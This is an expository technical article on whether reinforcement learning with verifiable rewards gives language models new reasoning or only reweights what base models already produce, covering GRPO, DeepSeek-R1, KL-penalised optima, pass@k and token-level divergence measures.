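# How Much Reinforcement Learning Changes a Language Model's Outputs, and Whether It Adds New Reasoning

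## The two models being compared, and what "new reasoning" can mean

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers use RL to make large language models much better at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a computer can check. The *base model* is the language model before this training, and the *RL-tuned model* is the same network afterwards. Researchers agree that the RL-tuned model gets more answers right, often by a wide margin, but they disagree about why. RL may add reasoning that the base model lacked, or it may only make the model use its existing abilities more often. The question is hard to settle partly because "new" has several meanings, and the same RL-tuned model can show new reasoning under one meaning but not under another.

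### How a language model produces a response

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one; this list of probabilities is the *next-token distribution*. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up. The complete output, with the written reasoning and the final answer, is a *response*. For a question $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

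$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Sampling* draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can yield different responses on different runs. A setting called *temperature* sharpens or flattens these probabilities by raising each one to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and stay the same at temperature 1. *Greedy decoding* is the limit at temperature zero and always takes the most probable token. If one token has probability 0.3 and another has 0.6, the first never appears under greedy decoding, so anyone who looks only at greedy output will conclude that the model can't produce it, even though it appears in about three samples out of ten at temperature 1.

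### What each stage of training does

*Pretraining* adjusts the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a *mid-training* stage then used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the models' mathematics, code and general knowledge. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. Given only a question, it may well add another question instead of an answer, so developers usually put fixed wording, called a *template*, around the question to get an answer.

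*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the text: the model now imitates example answers that people or other models have written.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), trains a language model by scoring its outputs with a program, without using example answers. The program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, and typically returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Earlier RL for language models scored outputs with a second model, which developers had trained on human preferences.

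### One GRPO update on one problem

Many RLVR experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A problem from the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, can illustrate it. How many pairs of integers $x$ and $y$, both from −100 to 100, satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$? The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so the solutions lie on two lines. One line contains 67 pairs and the other contains 51. Both contain (0, 0), so the answer is 117, and a solver who counts that pair twice gets 118.

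GRPO starts by sampling a group of responses to this question from the current model, say 16 of them. Suppose 4 end in 117 and 12 end in something else. The checker gives the 4 a reward of 1 and the 12 a reward of 0. GRPO then turns each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which measures how far that response beat its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean reward here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens of correct responses more probable in their contexts and those of wrong responses less probable. To limit the change, a clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty, which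 some recipes drop, grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. The algorithm then draws new groups of responses from the updated model and repeats the process.

Every part of a response gets the same credit, so a pointless detour in a correct response also gets +1.73. Rarer successes get more credit, and a single correct response among 16 would have had an advantage of 3.87. If all 16 responses are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that RL cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer, because there is no reward to learn from. GRPO therefore trains the current model on responses it already produces at least occasionally. This makes the "only amplifies" view plausible but doesn't prove it, because the current model at step 5,000 is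 no longer the base model and may sample responses that the base model hardly ever would.

### The dispute after DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It describes R1-Zero, a model made by applying GRPO to DeepSeek's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. During 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew steadily longer and contained more checking and more alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, and an intermediate version interrupted its work on an algebra problem to write "That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presented this as reasoning behaviour that had emerged from reward alone, and many people agreed. The analogy was with RL for games such as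 Go, where programs had found strategies that nobody had shown them.

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Its responses contained "Aha", "wait" and passages of self-checking before any RL. Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero's responses, but it did not necessarily come with higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues also attributed some of the growth in response length during RL to GRPO. As first published, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one.

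*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at intermediate points of pretraining and found that they got better at explicitly flagging errors as pretraining went on. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that one pretrained model spontaneously reflected on its own reasoning in about 0.6% of cases on a 500-problem subset of MATH. The sceptics' best-known result comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that base models overtake their RL-tuned successors when both get enough attempts at each problem. *DeepSeekMath* had raised a similar doubt before R1, reporting that RL improved the majority vote over several responses without raising the share of problems that at least one response solved.

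DeepSeek's paper contains evidence for both sides. Its appendix says that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already seen much written reasoning, and that some of the crawled web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Its conclusion says pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. They disagree about whether getting a model to do regularly what it used to do only occasionally, in 0.6% of cases, counts as creating something new.

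The word "wait" is weak evidence for or against RL adding new reasoning. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 RL runs that started from base models that almost never wrote it. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 runs. So accuracy can rise a lot without the word, and RL seldom introduces it. But a model can check its work without writing "wait", and the study counted only the word.

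### Four senses of "new"

A **new token** is one that the RL-tuned model ranks first at a position in a text where the base model ranks a different token first. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a version they trained with GRPO, and the two models' top-ranked tokens differed at about 4% of positions. This is a mild kind of novelty, because a token counts as new even if it was the base model's close second choice.

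A **new response** is a complete output that the base model would almost never write. By exact wording, nearly every long response is this improbable, even under the model that produced it. For example, a response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about $10^{-46}$. Calling a response new is therefore meaningful only relative to some standard, such as the probability of the base model's typical responses of similar length, or a comparison of meaning that ignores wording.

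A **new strategy** is a main idea for solving the problem that does not appear in some finite set of base-model samples. Whether a strategy counts as new therefore depends on the size of the set. A strategy that the base model uses once in 1,000 responses will be missing from 100 samples about 90% of the time, and from 2,048 samples about 13% of the time. The same problem arises with words, as in the one exception among the 18 runs of Kou and colleagues. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and its RL-tuned successor wrote it more than a hundred times as often. With half as many base samples, the count could easily have been zero. The set can also be too large. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would produce a correct solution, so a claim that "the base model can already do it" needs to specify a realistic number of attempts.

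A **new procedure** is a way of reasoning with no precedent in the training data. This is the strongest of the four claims and the hardest to test, because testing it requires access to the data and a decision about what counts as a precedent. AI systems produced proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026, which shows that they can reach new results, but we can't tell from the proofs which stage of training supplied the reasoning.

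The AIME problem shows how a response can be new in some of these senses and old in others. In Zhang and colleagues' illustrative comparison, the base model's response misses the overlap between the two families of solutions, while the RL-tuned model's response checks for it. The RL-tuned model habitually opens with "Alright", which is not the base model's top choice, so the first word is already a new token, and the response as an exact string is surely new. Whether the strategy is new depends on the base model's other samples. If 4 out of 16 already reach 117 by subtracting the shared pair, as in the GRPO example, the strategy is old. The procedure is old in any case, because subtracting the overlap is a textbook rule of counting that web-scale training data almost certainly includes. People could therefore cite this response as evidence either that RL taught the model to check for double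 counting or that it taught the model nothing, depending on which sense of "new" they use.

The base model may also rarely produce a response even when it gives nearly every token in that response a high rank in context. After one unlikely token, every later token may be the one the base model ranks first given the text so far.

### What counts as a base model

All four tests compare against the base model or its data, but "base model" can mean very different things. Olmo 3 is the clearest case because its records are open. To prepare the model for RL, Ettinger and colleagues added synthetic "thinking traces", which are long worked examples of reasoning, to the mid-training data. Some were designed to target backtracking and self-evaluation. The models that wrote the traces included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and o4-mini was itself trained with RL. A habit that Olmo 3 appears to have before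 RL may therefore have come indirectly from another model's RL.

The traces change the base model's behaviour before RL begins. Kou and colleagues found that Olmo 3's use of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, while its accuracy on the 500-problem MATH subset rose from 0.1% to 35.7%. RL starting from the finished base model then multiplied the word's frequency by about two and a half. Frequent use of "wait" is therefore new compared with the model at the end of pretraining, but not compared with what is usually called the base model, which has also been through mid-training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the mid-training data. When they replaced the word with "chicken" in that data and retrained, "Chicken" triggered reasoning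 too. They warn that seeing a behaviour after RL does not establish that the model lacked it before.

For most other models, nobody outside the developer can check what the pretraining data contained. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models, which many RL experiments start from, readily answer questions without a template, and they suspect that the pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. The template alone can greatly change the baseline score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on the MATH subset with no template and 0.0% with the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. An RL run that starts from that 0.0% will show a large gain, but much of it will be recovery of ability that the template had suppressed. *Echo Chamber* (2025) rightly warns that undisclosed pretraining data lead to spurious conclusions about what these models can do.

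### Why the answer matters

If RL mostly changes how often a model does things it could already do, developers can preview an RL-tuned model's behaviour, including unwanted behaviour, by sampling its base model many times. The preview would be imperfect, because a behaviour that appears in one in 100,000 samples is easy to miss and RL might still make it common. If RL instead builds procedures that the base model lacks, no amount of sampling from the base model will reveal them.

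The answer also affects where to use computing power. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining and mid-training took about 47 days, and all later stages, including RL, took about 9. If the base model limits what RL can achieve, better mid-training data should help more than further RL steps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this. In its tests on artificial reasoning problems, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest tasks outside the training range, with the same total compute. DeepSeek instead concluded from R1-Zero that the way to unlock a pretrained model's abilities is to use hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute for RL.

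## Theory: what reward training can and cannot add

For an idealised form of RLVR, the effect of training can be derived exactly. If training reached its optimum, with a penalty for drifting from the base model, it would only reweight the base model's responses, making some more likely and others less likely. Real training differs from this ideal in several ways, which can cause the model to lose abilities as well as gain them.

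### The optimum of RL with a penalty

Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the base model's probability of giving response $y$ to question $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the model in training, and $r(x,y)$ the reward. The idealised objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

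The penalty is a *KL divergence*, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over responses from the model in training, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

To find the best $\pi$, put both terms under one sum:

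$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The expression under the last fraction line does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

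The objective then equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z(x)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective has a unique maximum at $\pi = \pi^*$. This proof appears in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula for $\pi^*$ to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s.

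The optimum is a reweighting because it multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that depends only on the response's reward. A response with probability zero therefore stays at zero. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probabilities of all correct responses grow by the same factor. If the base model's correct solutions to a problem use algebra nine times as often as search, the optimal model's do too.

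For a problem that the base model solves with probability $p$, the success rate at the optimum is

$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000. A base success rate of 1% becomes about 99.5%, while a rate of $10^{-9}$ becomes only about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The difference comes from the penalty for moving away from the base model, which is $\beta \ln(1/p)$ for a model that keeps only its correct responses, in their old proportions. At $p$ = 1% the penalty is 0.46, well below the reward of 1. At $p = 10^{-9}$ it is 2.07, which exceeds the reward. The penalty equals the reward at a base rate of about one success in 22,000, where the optimum reaches 50%.

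The location of this cliff depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$ the factor is $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, and the optimum would make a correct answer almost certain even at a base rate of $10^{-9}$. Replacing the reference copy during training also moves the cliff. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained with ProRL, a recipe that does this periodically. If each round reached its optimum, every replacement would apply the factor again. With $\beta = 0.1$, a second round would raise the chance of a correct answer on the $10^{-9}$ problem from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to about 33%. The penalty alone therefore puts no firm limit on what RL can reach.

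A language model chooses one token at a time, and the same optimum can be written token by token, as *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) does for image generation. The optimal model multiplies each token's base probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's continuations from that token. Suppose a response can open in two ways, each with probability 50%, and the base model succeeds 2% of the time after one opening and 0.01% of the time after the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model chooses the better opening 99.3% of the time.

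### What the optimum cannot explain

Researchers often summarise success under repeated sampling with *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ responses solves. For a single problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. At the exact optimum, every problem's success rate is at least as high as before training, so pass@k cannot fall for any $k$, as Wu and colleagues prove in a later version of their paper. Yet Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL-tuned successors at large $k$, which must be due to something the formula for the optimum leaves out.

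One candidate is the lack of a penalty in some recipes. Wu and colleagues treat such recipes as the limit of the formula when the penalty becomes very weak, which keeps all correct responses in their old proportions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a tiny penalty, which keeps those proportions, from no penalty at all, which in their analysis makes the model collapse onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start. They are right to separate the two cases, because with $\beta$ at exactly zero, any mixture of correct responses earns full reward. The objective then no longer favours the old proportions, and the result depends on the course of training. A strategy that starts out more probable is sampled more often, so it gets more reinforcement and crowds out the others. This does no harm on problems that the strategy solves,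 but the preference may carry over to problems that need one of the others.

Wu and colleagues first explained the loss differently, with a theorem that RL always lowers the *entropy*, or spread, of the output distribution. Their later version contains a counterexample. A model might give one wrong response 90% of the time and one right response 10% of the time. If RL multiplies the weight of the right response by nine, each ends up at 50%, and entropy rises. Sharpening is therefore common but not mathematically necessary. The paper's subtitle also changed, from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

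### The support argument

The *support* of a model is the set of responses to which it gives more than zero probability. Wu and colleagues argue by induction over training steps that RLVR cannot add correct responses to the base model's support. The first update uses only responses sampled from the base model. If the base model gives a correct response zero probability, that response is never sampled, so no reward raises its probability and it stays at zero for the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step. As $k$ grows without bound, the RL-tuned model's pass@k therefore cannot end up above the base model's.

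The theorem is true but excludes nothing for language models, because they never give a token a probability of exactly zero. Their last layer is a *softmax*, which turns a score $s_i$ for each token into the probability $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. Exponentials are always positive, so every token, and therefore every finite response, has some probability. The support contains all possible texts both before and after RL, and the corollary compares two models that would both solve every problem eventually. Zeros do arise when the sampling program cuts off improbable tokens, but some recipes, such as that of Cheng and colleagues, train without a cut-off.

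Wu and colleagues acknowledge the point and replace zero with a small threshold, such as $10^{-4}$. A response now counts as supported if its probability exceeds the threshold, which should match the number of samples someone can draw. This version of the argument is strong because training also draws a limited number of samples, and RL cannot reward a response it never draws, whatever $\beta$ permits at the optimum. A response with probability 1% turns up in about 15% of groups of 16. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million responses. Even if all of them had come from the base model and answered a single question, a response with probability $10^{-9}$ would have had about a 0.5% chance of appearing once.

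The threshold version does not come with an equally strong theorem. Wu and colleagues bound the probability that one update can give to a response below the threshold. In the notation used here, and without any added exploration, the bound is

$$e^{1/\beta}\left(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a cut-off for the low-probability tail and $\delta$ is the largest allowed KL divergence from the base model. At $\beta = 0.1$ this exceeds 1 unless $\delta$ is below about $10^{-9}$. For any model that has changed noticeably, the bound permits every possible probability.

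Many failures in a row also don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. After 8,192 straight failures, its success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, the 95% confidence bound that Wu and colleagues calculate. The optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise that rate to 89%. Someone who had drawn only those 8,192 samples could easily mistake this for a new ability created by RL.

The support argument limits what RL can reward directly, but a response that training never samples can still gain probability indirectly. Every update changes weights that the network uses for all its responses, and making wrong responses less probable leaves more probability for everything else.

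### Composition: better steps, new solutions

The clearest indirect route is to make each step of a long solution more reliable. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It gets all twenty right with probability $0.5^{20}$, about once in a million tries. If RL raises each step to 90%, the model gets the whole solution right with probability $0.9^{20}$, about 12% of the time. A few thousand samples from the base model would almost certainly contain no complete solution, even though the base model could already produce every step.

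RL on the twenty-step problem itself would rarely get started. With 16 responses per group, only about one group in 65,000 would contain a correct response, and in all the others every advantage would be zero. The model therefore has to be rewarded for the steps on easier problems. If each step were a separate training problem with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum would raise its success rate from 50% to 99.995%, and the chain of twenty would then succeed 99.9% of the time. Applied directly to the twenty-step problem, the same formula gives a success rate of about 2%. Reweighting responses to easier problems can therefore improve performance on a harder problem more than reweighting responses to the harder problem itself.

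Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this obstacle the multiplicative barrier and built an experiment around it. To prevent models from relying on memorised knowledge, they generated problems from four artificial systems, each with its own rules for combining two elements. One system describes movements along a line, using letters for base-7 digits. In it, "FWD (ad)" means three steps forward and "BACK (ef)" means 33 steps back, and combining them gives "BACK (ec)", or 30 steps back. The other systems use rotor settings, knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's Cube.

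They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 steps, using only single-operation problems, 3,200 per system. They then tested the models on 800 problems that chain two to five operations. During this training, the models therefore never sampled a response to a multi-step problem or received a reward for one. Of the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 samples, 22.6% had a success rate of at least one in eight after RL. The average success rate on this 22.6% was about 60%.

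Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that RL creates new capabilities. They define a model as lacking a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, but 128 samples are far from exhaustive. In their own example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, and improving each step to 70% raises that to 17%. At the 0.24% rate, the model would have about a 73% chance of no success in 128 samples, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,048. Some of the problems they call impossible were probably ones the starting model could solve, but only rarely. The Llama and Gemma models had also already been through instruction tuning before RL.

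The mechanism is better supported than the label. The researchers posed each intermediate operation as a separate problem and multiplied the success rates. The correlations between this product and success on the whole chain ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. Part of this could come from a shared cause, such as better handling of the notation, which would help with both single steps and chains.

The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently. If one misunderstood rule caused every failure, twenty steps with a 50% success rate each would all succeed together half the time, and there would be no barrier. A model that checks its work and fixes mistakes can also succeed more often than the product of the step probabilities. The barrier is therefore highest in long chains where errors are unrelated and go uncorrected.

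Losses on single steps also multiply through a chain. If the success rate of one step drops from 90% to 45%, the success rate of the whole chain halves. RL made some single operations worse, especially in the Llama and Gemma models, and Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to an objective that rewards the average over all problems.

### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Composition assumes that the model already knows which steps to take. Cheng and colleagues add that choice to the mathematics. In their model, a response to question $x$ consists of a strategy $z$, drawn from a fixed finite library, followed by an answer $y$:

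$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\; \pi_w(y \mid x, z)$$

For a given question $x$, some strategies are valid and others are not. A list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called *features*, represents the question, and training does not change these features. The probability of strategy $z$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta_z \cdot \phi(x))$, so RL can change preferences only by adjusting the weights $\theta_z$. Because all questions share these weights, a preference learned on one question can affect another.

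How far it carries over depends on the overlap of the features. For a new question $x'$ and a training question $x_i$, Cheng and colleagues define the overlap as $c(x', x_i) = \phi(x') \cdot \phi(x_i) / \|\phi(x_i)\|^2$ and prove that after any amount of training

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[ \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)} \right]^{c(x', x_i)}$$

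If RL makes a strategy four times as probable on a training question, its weight on the new question doubles when the overlap is 0.5 and stays the same when the overlap is zero.

With long training and a vanishing penalty, only the strategies that score highest on the new question survive, and they keep their base proportions relative to one another. A strategy's score is the sum of the new question's overlaps with all training questions for which that strategy is valid. Suppose the base model approaches a new question by algebra 60% of the time, by search 30% and by coordinates 10%, and three training questions each overlap with it by 0.5. Algebra and coordinates are valid on all three, so each scores 1.5. Search is valid on two, so it scores 1.0. After RL, the model uses algebra 86% of the time, coordinates 14%, and search never. If only coordinates work on the new question, the chance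 of picking a valid strategy rises from 10% to 14%. If only search works, the chance falls from 30% to zero, even though search was valid on most of the training questions.

Under the same assumptions, supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies that appear in the example answers, whereas RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training questions.

One programming problem in their tests appears to show such a suppression. Qwen3-14B-Base solved it in 375 of 1,024 responses, and at least one of its correct programs began by sorting the inputs. After RL on mathematics and code, none of 1,024 responses was correct, and every program ran out of time. The drop is too large to be due to sampling chance. It is less clear whether a preference carried over from other questions caused it, because that explanation depends on feature overlaps for which Cheng and colleagues report no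 measurements.

The same mechanism can raise or lower pass@k without adding a strategy to the library. With $N$ attempts, a model nearly always solves a problem whose success rate is far above $1/N$ and nearly always misses one whose rate is far below it. Raising a problem's success rate from 20% to 90% therefore greatly improves single-attempt accuracy but barely changes pass@1,024. Pass@1,024 changes mainly when training moves problems' success rates above or below roughly 0.1%.

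Cheng and colleagues turn this into two sufficient conditions, which are easiest to read with numbers filled in:

- **Coverage shrinks** if RL removes every valid strategy on at least 10% of a benchmark's problems, while the base model succeeds more than 0.36% of the time on at least 97.5% of them. The base model's pass@1,024 is then more than 5 percentage points higher.
- **Coverage grows** if the base model succeeds at most 0.024% of the time on at least 10% of the problems, while the RL-tuned model succeeds more than 0.36% of the time on at least 97.5% of them. The RL-tuned model's pass@1,024 is then more than 2.5 points higher.

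These conditions are demanding. The condition for shrinking implies that the RL-tuned model misses more than twice as many problems as the base model, but on the 2024 AIME, Cheng and colleagues counted five misses for the RL-tuned model and three for the base. The theorem shows that reweighting can produce both outcomes, but not that it produced the ones they observed.

Several assumptions limit what the model can explain. Its features are fixed, whereas real RL updates the whole network, including the layers that represent the question. The training questions have orthogonal features, though Cheng and colleagues say this can be relaxed to linear independence. Training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps, so even a strategy with probability $10^{-9}$ is reinforced. This removes the sampling problem that is central to the support argument. The coverage theorem also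 assumes that a response succeeds whenever its strategy is valid, so it leaves out the improvement in single steps that drives composition.

The theoretical model's most important restriction is its fixed library of strategies. In the model, every strategy has some probability from the start, and RL cannot add new ones. A proof in this setting can therefore establish that coverage can improve without new strategies, but not that RL never creates them. Cheng and colleagues did find that 12.7% of the RL-tuned model's responses used a strategy missing from 16 base-model responses to the same question, but a sample that small would often miss a strategy the base model uses only occasionally.

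## Comparing the two models' probabilities token by token

Comparing probabilities avoids the problem of small samples, because a program can read off the base model's probability for any token, however rare. Researchers feed the same text to both models and compare the next-token distributions at every position. They have found that RL leaves most positions almost unchanged, and that when the preferred token does change, the new one was usually already among the base model's top candidates. This seems to support the view that RL only amplifies what the base model already does, although small changes at single tokens can add up to a large change in whole responses, and researchers can't tell from a probability shift whether the reasoning changed or only the wording.

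### Measuring the shift at one position

Suppose that three tokens can come next, and that RL has moved much of the probability from A to B:

| Token | Base model | RL-tuned model | ln(RL-tuned / base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The KL divergence also works for next-token distributions. It is the average of the last column, weighted by the RL-tuned model's probabilities:

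$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{RL} \,\|\, \mathrm{base}) = 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.37$$

The unit is the *nat* because the logarithms are natural. KL in the opposite direction, with the base model's probabilities as weights, is 0.40. KL has no upper limit, and is infinite if the second model gives zero probability to a token that the first can produce.

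Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, use the *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* instead, which compares each model with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{base} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{RL} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{base} + \mathrm{RL})$$

JS is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693). In the example, $m$ is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and JS is about 0.093. Studies of this kind usually call a position "high-divergence" when JS exceeds 0.1. The example falls below that threshold, even though the preferred token has changed and A has lost two thirds of its probability.

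Whether a position's JS exceeds the threshold also depends on whether the distributions are truncated. Meng and colleagues sampled with *top-p* truncation, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$ (here 0.7), drops the others and rescales the probabilities of those it keeps. They computed most of their divergences on these truncated distributions. In the example, the base model keeps A and B, at two thirds and one third, while the RL-tuned model keeps only B, so JS rises to 0.32. Truncation can also hide a shift. If RL raises the top token from 0.7 to 0.99, both models keep only that token and JS is zero. Meng and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions, but truncation can easily move a single position across the threshold.

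Two other measures use only the order of the tokens. *Top-k overlap* is the share of the RL-tuned model's $k$ most probable tokens that are also among the base model's top $k$. In the example, it is 0% for $k = 1$ and 100% for $k = 2$. *Rank shift* is the difference between a token's ranks in the two models. B is second in the base model and first in the RL-tuned model, so its rank shift is 1.

### Adding up over a whole response

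The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over responses from the RL-tuned model gives the *chain rule* for KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

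In words: take the KL at each position, average it over text that the RL-tuned model has written, and add up the positions.

Suppose the two models agree exactly at 950 positions of a 1,000-token response and differ at the other 50 as in the example. The differences add up to about 18.7 nats, or roughly 0.37 at each of the 50 positions. A typical response from the RL-tuned model is then about 130 million times as probable under that model as under the base model, even though the two agree at 95% of positions.

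JS values are useful for locating changes, but they can't be added up in this way to measure the total change. Fifty positions at 0.093 sum to 4.7, while the JS divergence between two distributions over whole responses cannot exceed 0.693. Meng and colleagues derive an exact counterpart of the chain rule, but its weight on each model changes from position to position, depending on how probable each model made the text so far.

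The chain rule also shows why it matters which model's text serves as the shared context. The comparison measures how the base model would have to change to produce the RL-tuned model's text, or, if the base model wrote the context, where the RL-tuned model would depart from it. Using the RL-tuned model's text can make the models look more alike than they are in use. In the AIME problem about integer pairs, suppose the RL-tuned model writes "But (0, 0) lies on both lines, so". The base model might seldom write that "But" on its own. Given those words, however, it may well subtract the shared pair with near certainty, and every later position will show a divergence close to zero.

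### Perplexity under the base model

*Perplexity* turns the probability of a whole response into an average per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is 2 if every token has probability 0.5, and about 1.11 if every token has probability 0.9. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

Yue and colleagues used perplexity to test whether a base model can already produce the reasoning of its RL-tuned version. For each of two problems from the 2024 AIME, they sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from an RL-tuned version, then computed each response's perplexity under the base model. The RL-tuned model's responses fell in the lower part of the range of the base model's own responses. They conclude that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses, and that the RL-tuned model's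 reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution.

Two problems are a small sample for that conclusion, but the bigger weakness is the use of perplexity, because one improbable token barely changes an average over a thousand. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9 under the base model, and one is replaced with a token that the base model would choose once in a million times. The response becomes 900,000 times less probable, yet its perplexity rises only from 1.111 to 1.126. The rise would be just as small if that token began the decisive idea, so perplexity would not reveal it.

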